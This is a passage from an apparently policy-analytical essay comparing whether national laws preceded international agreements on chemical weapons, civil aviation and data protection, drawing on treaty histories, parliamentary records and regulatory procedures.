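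### One plant, from the treaty text to the inspectors

A hypothetical plant in Ohio makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. The chemical is used in inks and dyes, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. The plant's output is well above the Convention's thresholds for this chemical, which are one tonne for declaration and ten tonnes for inspection.

The US has promised to report the plant's address, capacity and output, but the company has made no such promise and may regard its output as a trade secret. The US Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* requires the government to issue regulations that make such firms keep records and file reports. Officials compile the reports and send them to The Hague. Britain's National Authority does the same through a secure online database. On 23 September 2025 it filed its forecast of 2026 activity at Schedule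 2 and 3 sites, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

The OPCW then picks the Ohio plant for inspection and tells the US government, which normally has six hours to notify the owner. An FBI agent has to accompany the inspectors. The act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining them, presumably so that firms don't fear being fined for unrelated violations.

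The owner can refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". The government must then ask a judge for a search warrant, which the judge must grant if officials show, among other things, that the plant has to report under the act and that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures. Anyone who obstructs an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and up to a year in prison if they do so knowingly.

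Once inside, the inspectors compare the firm's records with the declaration. They examine the feed lines, reaction vessels and waste equipment, and take samples to check that the plant is not making undeclared scheduled chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needs national law to bind private companies. Without the US implementing act, the government could not make a company report, and an owner could keep inspectors out by refusing entry. But negotiators settled the treaty in 1992, and it entered into force in 1997, before Congress passed the act in 1998.

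### The laws that came late

Australia's chemical weapons act dates from February 1994, a year after the Convention opened for signature and three years before it took effect (Australian Government, 1994). The act set up permits for facilities and gave national inspectors powers of entry. Australia's domestic regulation came first if measured against the Convention's entry into force, but its parliament was working from a finished treaty text.

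The US ratified the Convention days before it took effect, and Congress passed the implementing act about eighteen months later. The Commerce Department still had to write the detailed rules for firms. It did not propose them until 21 July 1999, more than two years after the first industrial declaration was due (Federal Register, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, 1999). Throughout that period, the US had one of the world's largest chemical industries and expected other countries to report on their plants, but it had no working system for reporting on its own.

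Congress also used the act to narrow what the US had agreed to:

- The President may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Convention has no such exception for challenge inspections.
- No sample may leave the country for analysis. At Schedule 3 plants the Convention already makes off-site analysis depend on the inspected state's agreement, so there Congress was only refusing in advance.
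- Firms need not report mixtures with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The Convention left such limits to guidelines that the parties would approve together.

People who want national law to come first can fairly cite this history. If Congress had legislated in 1990, other governments would have known what kind of inspection it would accept before they settled the treaty's text. But they might then have had to write Congress's exceptions into the treaty for everyone.

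Other countries were slow too. India passed its act in 2000. The official reasons for it, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, mention the need to collect data from industrial units "scattered all over the country". *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, a document from India's National Authority (NACWC), shows that Parliament copied articles of the Convention into a schedule and gave them the force of law.

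By October 2003, so many parties lacked adequate laws that the parties adopted an action plan to fix the problem. Only about a third said at the time that their legislation covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), an unsigned blog post and not a strong source. OPCW (2021) counted 158 of 193 parties with some implementing law and 118 with laws covering every "initial measure", the minimum for a country with no weapons or plants to declare. By 31 July 2025, the numbers had risen to 166 and 130, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

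Twenty-eight years after the treaty took effect, 67 percent of its parties had the minimum law in full. Another 36 countries had part of it, and 27 had reported none. Only nine of those 27 answered the OPCW's latest request for an update. The figures come from governments' own reports, and the criteria changed in 2013, so the rise since 2003 is only approximate.

The gap did not stop governments from destroying their declared weapons. It matters more for private actors, because someone who makes a nerve agent in a country without a full law may not be committing a crime there, even though the treaty requires that country to make it one. Such a law is also little use against a government that breaks its own promise. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of precedents for AI agreements, recounts how Syria used chemical weapons and did not comply with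 OPCW inspections. The other parties then suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty.

### Applying the four dates

The order of events depends on whether we are dating rules for states' own weapons or rules for firms.

| | States' own weapons | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| First national law in a major state | 1985, US law on destroying old stocks | 1984, export licences for precursors |
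| First international principle | 1899, Hague declaration | 1985, first Australia Group meeting |
| First operative international rule | 1900 for gas shells, 1928 for all use of gas, 1997 for possession | Common export controls after 1985, declarations and inspections in 1997 |
| Spread of national law | Mostly a matter of orders and budgets | From 1994, reaching 166 parties by July 2025 |

The first column shows that the strict version of the sequencing claim is false. Neither the Hague declaration nor the Geneva Protocol seems to have depended on a law on gas weapons in any major state when it took effect. Both agreements were weak, but domestic regulation would not have supplied the inspections and the ban on stockpiles that they lacked. Their weakness therefore doesn't show that an effective agreement would have needed domestic regulation first.

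The second column supports the claim better. The countries that licensed exports in 1984 included the US, West Germany and Japan, and a treaty covering the chemical industry could hardly have worked without them. Negotiators also knew about such rules, since Article XI requires parties to review their "existing national regulations in the field of trade in chemicals" and bring them into line with the Convention. If export licensing counts as regulating the technology, the strict version of the claim still holds for firms.

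But it holds only in a weak form. Export licences control what crosses a border, while the Convention requires a country to know what its factories make for domestic customers, admit foreign inspectors, and punish anyone who makes a chemical weapon. Nearly all the national law on these matters came after the treaty text and drew on it. The American act repeats the Convention's definition of a toxic chemical almost word for word, and India attached the treaty to its own act. Neither country is likely to have opened its private chemical plants to international inspectors without the Convention.

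It is harder to judge what domestic regulation contributed to the agreement itself. Export licensing had accustomed chemical firms to reporting sensitive sales to governments, which probably made the treaty's demands seem less strange. The American decision to destroy old stocks made disarmament easier. But the end of the Cold War explains both the 1990 agreement with the Soviet Union and the completion of the Convention two years later, and neither government had to regulate its industry to reach the 1990 deal. Hoover Institution contributor Lena Trabucco credits disaster, treaty law and institutions. In her account, the gas attacks of the First World War motivated the Geneva Protocol, and the Convention later added a body with the power to verify compliance.

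Industry's consent probably mattered more than any earlier statute, and companies gave it in Canberra before governments imposed the inspections on them. The treaty then gave companies a commercial reason to keep supporting it. From April 2000, parties could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other, so a country that stayed out would have cut its producers off from most of their foreign customers.

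## Did international aviation standards lead or follow national law?

Aircraft easily cross borders, so governments tried to agree on international rules for flight when few had national ones. Their first attempt failed, and the second succeeded without the United States, which chose to regulate at home first.

### A failed treaty and a boat race

In 1908 at least ten German balloons landed in France, carrying more than 25 aviators, most of them army officers. The French government, worried about an incident, invited the European powers to a conference in Paris in 1910. Nineteen states attended. According to *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, by Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt, the delegates had no acceptable plan when they met. They left with a draft convention of 55 articles and three annexes, covering registration, airworthiness certificates and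 rules of the air.

The delegates had very little national law to copy. The Paris police had required permits for balloon flights since 1784. In 1908 the council of Kissimmee, Florida, claimed control of the air to a height of twenty miles and recommended buying an aeroplane to enforce its rules. National decrees on aviation first appeared in 1910.

The conference adjourned without agreement and never met again. A secret report by Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, written in or after September 1912, attributes this to a dispute over principle, in which Britain held that a state controls the air above its soil and the German delegates held that the air is free to all. Sand and colleagues think that most delegations already accepted state control and disagreed over whether a state had to apply the same restrictions to foreign aircraft as to its own. The two accounts are more similar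 than they seem, because a state that must treat foreign aircraft like its own has given up much of its control.

Britain then tried to use national law to win the argument abroad. In 1910 the Home Office drafted an Aerial Navigation Bill that asserted sovereignty over the air. According to the committee, officials wanted a law partly "to strengthen the hands of the British delegates" if talks resumed, and partly to encourage smaller countries to resist German pressure. They thought even an unpassed bill would be useful, because diplomats could cite it. This is Schelling's point about negotiators who gain by having little freedom to concede. But the bill covered every subject in the failed draft convention, so the international text had shaped the national one before either became law.

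Parliament never found time for the bill. In the spring of 1911, aeroplanes flew over the crowds at the University Boat Race and at a flying display in Hendon, and an accident in Paris killed the French war minister. Parliament quickly passed a much shorter Aerial Navigation Act, which let a minister ban flights over chosen areas to protect the public. Offenders faced up to six months in prison or a £200 fine. The Committee of Imperial Defence complained at the time that the government still had no power to restrict flights for defence, and Parliament added that power in 1913. *The Paris Convention of 1910*, a history by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, nonetheless describes the 1911 act as a defence measure.

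France issued its own decree in November 1911, and Germany, Russia, Italy and others followed before the war. A few international rules were already in place. Austria-Hungary and Germany had agreed in 1898 on how to treat military balloons that drifted over their frontier, and France and Germany exchanged letters in July 1913 on flights between them. The 1898 agreement needed no statute because, as with gas shells, the governments were mainly giving orders to their own officers.

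### The treaty of 1919

The First World War settled the argument over who controls the air. The Netherlands and Switzerland closed their airspace in August 1914, the Dutch shot down aircraft that ignored the ban, and other neutral states protested against every intrusion. These actions did more than any aviation statute to establish that states have sovereignty over their airspace.

A commission of the Paris peace conference began drafting a new convention in March 1919. *Regulation of International Air Navigation under the Paris Convention* (Bouve, 1935) reports that it worked from a British and a French text, each with 26 articles and its own technical annexes. The Paris Convention opened for signature on 13 October 1919 and entered into force on 11 July 1922. ICAO finds remarkable similarities between the convention and the 1910 draft, even in the exact wording of articles and annexes.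 So negotiators had worked out much of the treaty's content before the major states had regulated flying.

The annexes covered subjects such as markings, log books, pilots' licences and signals. One air traffic rule, in an English text kept by the Czech Chamber of Deputies, required the higher of two aeroplanes approaching to land to keep clear of the lower one. Such a rule is useful only if both pilots follow it. The annexes had the same legal force as the treaty, and a permanent commission could amend them as technology changed.

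Britain wrote its national rules while it was negotiating international ones. Parliament passed an Air Navigation Act in February 1919, and civil flying resumed under new regulations on 1 May, when British delegates were still in talks in Paris. A second act in 1920 gave the government power to carry out the convention. Elsewhere the convention usually came first. Sand and colleagues write that its provisions became part of the members' national legislation, and that national air law in Europe had been very limited before then.

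National law came before the international agreement but doesn't seem to have made it possible. Britain and France both had binding rules in 1911, eight years before the convention was written and eleven before it took effect. But the British act of 1911 only closed areas to aircraft. It did not cover pilot licensing or aircraft inspection, which took up most of the convention's annexes.

### The country that tried its own rules first

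The United States helped draft the Paris Convention and signed it, but never ratified it. Congress passed the first federal statute to regulate civil flying, the *Air Commerce Act*, in May 1926, and the president sent the convention to the Senate four weeks later. William MacCracken, the new head of aviation at the Commerce Department, issued the first national regulations on 31 December 1926, according to the Federal Aviation Administration.

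In February 1929 the State Department recommended that the Senate suspend work on the treaty because the Commerce Department wanted to try out its own regulations first. That June the government sent MacCracken to Paris to discuss amendments to the convention. His instructions, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (MacCracken)* (1929), show how a national law can limit a negotiator. Germany had proposed that countries register aircraft by the owner's place of residence, regardless of nationality. The Secretary of State told MacCracken not to support this because the 1926 act allowed only citizens to register private aircraft.

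The instructions also suggested simplifying the convention's annexes and bringing them closer to American rules, which were "much less complex and exhaustive". That would make ratification easier. The government was willing to keep the international commission "as a clearinghouse for information, but not as a regulatory body".

This was a deliberate policy of regulating at home first, and it was one reason the US stayed out of the main aviation treaty for as long as the treaty lasted. Lyall attributes the American absence to the convention's link with the League of Nations, which the US had refused to join, and the 1929 instructions do include a request for the commission to be independent of the League. The US also had no settled national law in the first seven years after it signed, and it did not ratify the convention in that period either.

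Meanwhile, the United States made narrower agreements. It had an informal arrangement with Canada from 1920, six years before it had a federal aviation statute. In 1929 it offered similar deals to France, Germany and others, as the U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the French Ambassador (Claudel)* records. It also signed a convention for the Americas in Havana in 1928 and ratified it in 1931. National law did come before that convention, but Sand and colleagues say the convention's drafters modelled it on the Paris Convention, so American negotiators were indirectly accepting many European rules.

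### How much of the Chicago Convention was American?

By 1944 the US had the world's largest fleet of transport aircraft, and it invited allied and neutral states to Chicago to plan for peacetime aviation. Fifty-four attended, and they disagreed most about economics, according to Sand, Lyon and Pratt's *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*. Britain wanted an international body to fix routes and fares. The US wanted one with executive powers over technical matters but only an advisory role in economic ones. The compromise left most commercial rights for governments to negotiate later.

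American influence was strongest on the main text. According to ICAO, the conference used the US draft convention as the basis for the air navigation articles and a Canadian draft for those on the organisation. An American chaired the group that wrote the navigation articles. But the opening article, on sovereignty, repeats the Paris Convention almost word for word.

The technical annexes had more varied sources. Ten subcommittees drafted them, and an American chaired only the one on maps. Sand and colleagues credit the commission set up under the Paris Convention with much helpful groundwork. Edward Warner, an American official who reported on the technical committee's work, wrote in *International Airworthiness Standards* (1945) that existing American regulations might have to change drastically if governments adopted the draft on airworthiness. A transport aircraft with one engine stopped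 would have to climb at about 200 feet a minute, twice the American minimum. Every type of aircraft would need an operating manual, which the US required only for transport types. Warner still wanted the US to give common standards a fair trial.

So the annexes did not simply copy American law, at least on airworthiness. American delegates had a practical starting point in their country's experience, as the British and French had in their own drafts in 1919. But by then engineers in many countries had been working with the Paris rules for two decades, so it would be hard to tell which parts came from American regulations and which came from Europe.

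The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, was probably easier for the US to join than its predecessor because its annexes were not part of the treaty and a country could depart from a standard if it said so. The annexes to the earlier Paris Convention had bound members like the treaty itself, and American lawyers had worried that the Senate could not hand such rule-making to a foreign commission, though Bouve thought they were mistaken. The US Senate approved the Chicago Convention in July 1946, and it took effect on 4 April 1947.

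### From a vote in Montreal to a pilot's licence

ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them in the convention's 19 annexes. A new one usually takes about two years:

1. An expert group drafts a proposal.
2. The Air Navigation Commission, a technical body within ICAO, reviews it and sends it to governments and industry for comment.
3. The commission revises the text, and the Council, on which 36 states sit, votes on it. Adoption of an annex or an amendment needs two thirds.
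4. The Council sends the text to all 193 members. It becomes effective after three months or more unless a majority of them object.

Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes the first three steps in making a standard, and the Chicago Convention sets the voting rules. Under Article 37, members promise to work towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their regulations. Under Article 38, a country that finds it impracticable to meet a standard must immediately notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. If the Council amends an existing standard, a country that will not change its rules must give notice within 60 days. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains that the duty to notify does not cover recommended practices.

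Sources disagree about how binding the standards are. Sand and colleagues reported a general view that the annexes were only recommendations, except over the high seas, where the convention makes ICAO's rules of the air apply directly. A 1948 New Zealand report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, described members as obliged to implement the standards. In practice, a government can opt out, but it must do so openly, and other countries may then refuse to recognise its certificates. Article 33 requires them to accept a foreign certificate of airworthiness or pilot's licence only if the rules it was issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards.

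The standard on spoken English is one example. In 1996 two airliners collided near Delhi, killing 349 people, and investigators cited one crew's poor English as one of the causes. In March 2003 ICAO's Council adopted a six-level scale of language ability and required pilots on international flights to reach at least level 4 by March 2008. The US already required its pilots to speak English, so the FAA mainly had to print "English Proficient" on their licences. The EU wrote the scale into its 2011 regulation on pilot licensing, which bars pilots from using the radio on the job without a language endorsement. The EU requires level 4 speakers to be retested every four years, although ICAO recommends every three. Many countries missed the 2008 deadline, and ICAO let them publish plans for meeting the standard and take up to three more years.

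In each case, a national or EU regulation bound the pilot, and an official could withhold the pilot's licence. But the scale and the deadline did not come from those regulations. For new technical rules of this kind in aviation, the international text now usually comes first and national law follows. This works because almost every member already has an aviation statute to which the new rule can be added.

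### Who grounds an airline?

ICAO cannot fine a country or ground an aircraft. For its first half-century it largely trusted governments to report honestly on themselves, and it made safety audits compulsory only in 1999. Its auditors check eight parts of a country's oversight system. The first is primary legislation, and the others include trained inspectors, licensing and the power to correct faults. In the mid-2020s the average country had implemented roughly 70 percent of what the auditors check. Scores tend to be higher for legislation than for qualified technical staff, so many countries that have the necessary laws lack the staff to apply them.

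The US started enforcing ICAO standards before those audits existed. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The FAA began to look at how other governments supervised their airlines, and in 1992 it set up a permanent programme, International Aviation Safety Assessments. The programme assesses foreign regulators, not individual airlines, against ICAO's standards on licensing, operations and airworthiness rather than American ones. If a regulator fails, its country drops to Category 2. Airlines from that country may keep their existing flights to the US under closer inspection but may not add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

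The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 for failing to meet international safety standards, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States, their most important foreign market. Mexico's Congress amended the civil aviation law in the spring of 2023, largely to satisfy the FAA, which restored Category 1 that September. International standards thus led to a change in Mexican law, but only after the FAA had restricted Mexican airlines' access to American airports.

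This makes national law essential to an effective aviation regime, but the enforcement came 45 years after the Chicago Convention took effect, whereas the sequencing claim puts national law first. The US enforces a standard that Mexico had accepted decades earlier. Article 6 of the convention lets any country refuse scheduled flights from abroad, but the US enforcement depends on the size of the American market. A small country could run the same programme, but few foreign legislatures would change a law to keep flying there. Trager and colleagues want to copy this arrangement for AI.

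### Noise

Aircraft noise is a clearer case of national law coming first. In 1968, after people near many airports had suffered from jet noise, Congress told the FAA to set noise limits. The limits took effect in December 1969 and applied to new types of large jet. Manufacturers had to show that noise at three points (below the take-off path, to the side of the runway and below the landing approach) stayed under a ceiling that rose with the aircraft's weight. ICAO's Council adopted a similar noise annex sixteen months later, in April 1971.

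The American rule probably shaped the annex, since American firms built most of the world's large jets and no manufacturer wanted to design one engine for the US and another for everyone else. This fits Bradford's account of how large markets export their rules. But governments had already met in London in 1966 to discuss aircraft noise, and ICAO's Assembly had called for international action in 1968. Without the American rule, ICAO would probably still have adopted a noise annex in the 1970s, though perhaps a later or weaker one.

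### Carbon emissions

The EU tried something similar with carbon dioxide, but failed to get its rule adopted internationally. The Kyoto climate protocol of 1997 had left emissions from international flights to ICAO, which produced no binding limit in the following decade. In 2008 the EU decided to include airlines in its emissions trading system, in which firms must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. From January 2012 the law covered every flight into or out of an EU airport, for its whole distance. US airlines argued in court that on a flight from San Francisco to London, only about 9 percent of the emissions occurred in EU airspace. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against them in December 2011, reasoning that an airline that chooses to land in Europe comes under European law.

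Foreign governments did not accept that. In February 2012 China told its airlines not to take part without permission, and Airbus complained that China was holding up aircraft orders. The US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the charge on flights to and from other continents, officially to give ICAO time to agree on a global scheme. Flights within Europe stayed in the system.

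ICAO's Assembly agreed in 2013 to develop such a scheme and adopted it in October 2016. The EU caps emissions and makes airlines hold allowances for all of them, though it gave many away free. ICAO's scheme instead lets airlines emit as much as they like but makes them pay for reductions elsewhere to offset growth above a baseline. Participation is voluntary until 2027, when most countries with large aviation industries have to join.

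Both disputes began when a large market regulated alone while talks at ICAO continued. The noise limits applied to the aircraft itself, and a jet built to meet them is quieter wherever it flies. The emissions charge applied to journeys, so an airline could pay it on European routes and change nothing elsewhere. This meant that Bradford's condition that separate versions must be impractical did not hold. The EU was also charging for foreign aircraft's emissions over other countries and the open sea. The US assessment programme is intrusive too, but it holds governments to standards they have already agreed to, whereas in 2012 there was no agreed emissions standard for the EU to enforce.

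Drezner's view that global rules work only when the largest markets agree explains the outcome fairly well. China and the US had enough leverage to make the EU back down. The European law probably still sped up the global scheme, because governments that wanted to stop the charge had to offer an alternative. They offered offsets, which most of them preferred and which cost their airlines less.

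## Did data protection agreements lead or follow national law?

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. It is a better example of domestic regulation coming first than chemical weapons or aviation. European governments passed binding laws in the 1970s, signed a treaty based on them in 1981, and later used access to European data to encourage similar laws elsewhere. But shared principles existed before most of the early laws, and the US never joined the treaty.

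### Who wrote the first rules?

The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection act in 1970, which covered only the state's public offices. That year the US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which let people dispute what credit bureaus recorded about them. In 1973 Sweden passed the first national law on personal data in general.

| Year | National or state law | International step |
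|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Hesse; US law on credit files | |
| 1973 | Sweden | Council of Europe resolution on companies |
| 1974 | US Privacy Act, for federal agencies only | Council of Europe resolution on public bodies |
| 1977 | West Germany | |
| 1978 | France | |
| 1980 | | OECD Guidelines |
| 1981 | | Convention 108 opens for signature |
| 1984 | Britain | |
| 1985 | | Convention 108 enters into force |

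The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, began studying data protection in 1968. Its experts spent 1972 drafting principles for companies that keep electronic files on people. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft resolution on the protection of the privacy of individuals* (1973), the experts drew on the Hesse and Swedish acts, a Belgian bill and the American credit law. Very few member states had legislated, and the experts wanted to act "before new divergencies arise" between national laws. Ministers adopted the principles in September 1973 and a similar set for public bodies in 1974, both as non-binding resolutions.

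The first international principle drew on only a little national law. West Germany and France, which any European agreement needed, did not yet have general data protection laws. Both had them by the time the binding treaty opened for signature in 1981. This case is therefore consistent with the strict version of the sequencing claim, as long as non-binding resolutions do not count as agreements.

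It is less clear whether the resolutions caused the national laws that followed. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) lists seven member states with general laws (Austria, Denmark, France, West Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden) and finds that all conformed to the resolutions. But Sweden's act came before either resolution. The West German government sent its bill to parliament in September 1973, the month ministers adopted the first one. The French act followed a scandal in 1974 over a plan to link government files through a single identity number. These three countries would probably have legislated anyway, though the resolutions may have made the laws more alike.

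The experts had proposed this order in 1972, with countries first passing laws based on the resolutions and then reinforcing them with a binding agreement. This is close to the sequencing claim, except that the plan began with principles that governments had agreed on together. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe later credited the resolutions with making the treaty much easier to negotiate.

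### Why states with and without laws wanted an agreement

Once companies could send files abroad, a firm could escape its country's data protection law by moving its processing to a "data haven", a country with weaker rules or none. Some governments therefore required a licence to export personal data. Licences protected the law but obstructed banks, airlines and credit card companies, which depended on sending data across borders.

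The negotiators considered two solutions. Under the first, each country would ban any processing within its borders of foreign residents' data that was illegal where those people lived. Each country would have kept its own standards, so a company might have had to follow a dozen sets of rules at a single site. The negotiators preferred the second solution, a common core of principles that every party would write into its own law.

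Convention 108, the resulting treaty, offers free movement of data in return. A party may not block data transfers to another party solely on privacy grounds, with two main exceptions. It may block types of data that it protects specially if the other party offers no equivalent protection, and it may block data that would pass through another party on the way to a country outside the treaty.

The treaty also requires domestic regulation to come first, in the sense that each party must have its data protection measures in force by the day the treaty binds it. Voluntary codes are not enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention set no such deadline for legislation.

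In practice, a country could get around this. Spain ratified the convention in 1984, according to the Council of Europe's *Spain*, but Mondaq's *Data Protection Laws of the World Handbook* (2013) dates its first data protection act to 1992. Until then it had little more than an article in its 1978 constitution. Spain's was one of the five ratifications the convention needed to take effect, alongside those of Sweden, France, Norway and West Germany. The convention entered into force on 1 October 1985, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals*. Without Spain, it would not have taken effect until after Britain ratified it in 1987.

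The OECD, which included the US, Japan, Canada and Australia, worked on the same problem in parallel. In the preface to its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980), the OECD counted nine members with laws and five with draft bills. It described national efforts as "a solid basis for international action" but feared that differences between national laws would disrupt banking and insurance. National laws thus helped bring about an agreement partly because their differences created a problem that it had to solve.

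The OECD Guidelines set out eight principles, including collecting data lawfully, using it only for stated purposes and letting people see and correct their records. Some members wanted a binding convention, but the OECD left that for later. The Guidelines also influenced countries that had no data protection law yet. An Australian judge, Michael Kirby, chaired the group that drafted them, and Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites them in its preamble.

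### Britain legislates to keep its data

Britain had studied data protection for a decade without acting. One official committee recommended privacy principles in 1972, and another proposed a data protection authority in 1978. In March 1981, two months after Convention 108 opened for signature, the government announced that it would legislate.

According to Hansard (1983), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Lord Chancellor told the House of Lords that the purpose of the data protection bill, "apart from its intrinsic merits", was to let Britain ratify the convention. He expected countries with data protection laws to restrict exports to those without them. Lord Elwyn-Jones, for the opposition, said the convention had "presented a pistol to the Government's head". By then, industry, trade unions and civil liberties groups were all asking for a law.

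The Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, made the same argument in the Commons that April. According to Hansard, he said there had been few reported cases of misuse of computer files in Britain, but that the country must not give others "any excuse for sanctions". In terms of the two-state example, Britain saw a small benefit at home from regulating alone, and the threat of losing data gave it enough additional reason to regulate.

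An election interrupted the bill, and Parliament passed a new version in July 1984. Its eight principles came from the convention, but Whitelaw traced them back to the British committee of 1972. The opposition also used the convention to challenge the government, with Elwyn-Jones arguing that an exemption for immigration control might breach it.

Britain's own law clearly followed the international agreement. But other countries' laws had made the threat to restrict data exports to Britain credible, and those countries could have carried it out without a treaty. The convention added a common standard that Britain could meet once, instead of satisfying each country separately.

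### The regulators who pushed for a European directive

Convention 108 did not bring every member of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, up to the same standard. By the end of the 1980s Italy, Greece, Belgium, Spain and Portugal still had no general data protection act. In 1995 the EU adopted a directive, a law that each member state must carry out through its own legislation. The directive required every member to have a data protection law and an independent authority to enforce it. In return, members could no longer block data transfers to each other on privacy grounds.

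In *Building Transnational Civil Liberties*, the political scientist Abraham Newman (2008) attributes the directive to the work of national regulators. He argues that the data protection authorities some countries had created in the 1970s had expertise, legal powers and contacts with each other. They wanted common European rules because data could otherwise escape their control. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, was in no hurry, and many companies and governments opposed strict rules. The authorities persuaded the Commission and the governments partly by threatening to block data flows within Europe, which would have disrupted the planned single market.

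Countries without data protection rules faced a real threat of losing access to data from abroad. In 1989 the French data protection authority would not let Fiat's French branch send staff records to Italy until the Italian parent company signed a contract promising to protect them to French standards. The 1990 agreement on abolishing border checks between the Schengen countries required each country to have data protection rules before it could exchange police data through the shared computer system. Belgium, one of the five original Schengen countries, passed its law in 1992.

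Newman traces these events to test his account against two established theories of European integration. Liberal intergovernmentalism explains EU laws as bargains between national governments, especially those of the largest states, with each government usually representing its country's main economic interests. The theory has trouble explaining a strict law that powerful firms and several governments resisted. It could explain part of the support for the directive, because the French and West German governments had a reason to want the same rules for everyone when their own companies already had to follow them.

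The other theory, neofunctionalism, gives the leading role to European institutions and to groups that gain from integration, as cooperation in one area creates pressure for cooperation in others. On data protection, the Commission was slow to lead. In the late 1970s it waited to see what the Council of Europe would produce, and in 1981 it only recommended that member states ratify Convention 108. It did not propose a directive until 1990. But the single market did matter, as the theory holds. A threat to stop data at the French border carried more weight once governments had promised to remove the borders.

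A third explanation, suggested by the Lord Chancellor in 1983, is that continental countries feared official files more than Britain did because of their recent past. This may explain why West Germany legislated early. But Italy and Greece had also lived under dictatorships, and they were the last members to pass laws, in 1996 and 1997, after the directive required them to.

Newman's account best explains the timing and strictness of the rules. His book, *Protectors of Privacy*, adds evidence from archives, statistics, and interviews with politicians, officials, companies and campaigners. But this is one case, so it cannot show how much the regulators would have achieved without a European single market to disrupt.

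This case is also the best evidence so far of how national law can cause an international rule. The laws of the 1970s created officials with a lasting interest in wider rules and the power to make it difficult to do without them. The British aviation act of 1911, which only closed areas to aircraft, created no such officials. But the EU could also adopt the directive by a qualified majority, so a few reluctant governments could not stop it, whereas negotiators of an ordinary treaty cannot outvote a country that refuses to join.

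### How an adequacy decision works

The directive also restricted exports of personal data to countries outside the EU that lacked "adequate" protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018 and applies in member states without implementing laws, kept this system. The Commission can declare a country's protection adequate in the following way:

1. It studies the country's privacy law, the independence and powers of its regulator, the remedies open to individuals, and the limits on access by police and intelligence agencies. It also considers international commitments, particularly membership of Convention 108.
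2. It negotiates with the country over any gaps. The country may amend its law or add special rules for data from Europe.
3. It publishes a draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives a non-binding opinion.
4. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft, and the Commission adopts the decision if they approve.
5. Companies may then send personal data to that country much as they would within the EU. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years and can withdraw it, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it.

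The Court ruled in 2015 that "adequate" protection means protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, though a country need not use the same methods. A company can still export data to a country that has no adequacy decision, usually by signing standard contract clauses, but it must check for itself whether the country's laws undermine those clauses.

Schwartz (2013), in *EU US Privacy Collision*, sees the EU's power to block data transfers as an important support for its influence on privacy rules abroad. For example, the European Commission doubted the independence of South Korea's regulator, so Korea reorganised it in 2020 and received an adequacy decision in 2021. Japan added special rules for European data before getting its decision in 2019. Australia extended its privacy act to companies in 2000 but exempted most small businesses, and European regulators advised the next year that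 its protections fell short.

The restriction applied to data leaving Europe, which European regulators could stop at the source, whereas the EU's charge on airline emissions required foreign airlines to pay for emissions over other countries. The restriction therefore met more of Bradford's conditions for exporting a rule through market power.

### How much of the spread did Europe cause?

According to Greenleaf's *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (2025), 172 countries had such laws by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year had passed their first law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives a lower total, so the number depends partly on what one counts. With so few countries left without a law, Greenleaf now considers revisions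 of existing laws more important than new ones.

We cannot tell from these counts how many of the laws exist because of the EU. CEPA, a Washington think tank that maps the GDPR's spread, says countries adopt European-style rules because they share Europe's concerns and because they want to keep data flowing. Only the second motive depends on European pressure. Researchers can try to separate the two in several ways.

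One way to tell where a national law came from is to compare texts. The EU directive requires an independent regulator and special protection for sensitive data such as health records, and the OECD Guidelines require neither. A law in Africa or Latin America that contains both probably drew on a European model. But a legislature may copy a good text without any pressure, and the European model might be Convention 108 instead of EU law.

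Researchers can also test statistically whether countries that trade more with the EU legislate sooner than similar countries that trade less. This is difficult because the EU's main trading partners often resemble it in other ways, and some hope to join it. Albania's 2024 law expressly follows the GDPR, but Albania is a candidate for membership and has to adopt EU law in any case.

The strongest evidence usually comes from what legislators said and did at the time, as in Britain in 1983 or South Korea in 2020. This evidence covers individual countries, so it cannot produce a global percentage. EU pressure was decisive in some countries, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because most countries with privacy laws have never received an adequacy decision. Newman finds that the EU's comprehensive approach spread much further than the American preference for self-regulation, even though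 the US dominated the technology.

### Where early laws did not lead to agreement

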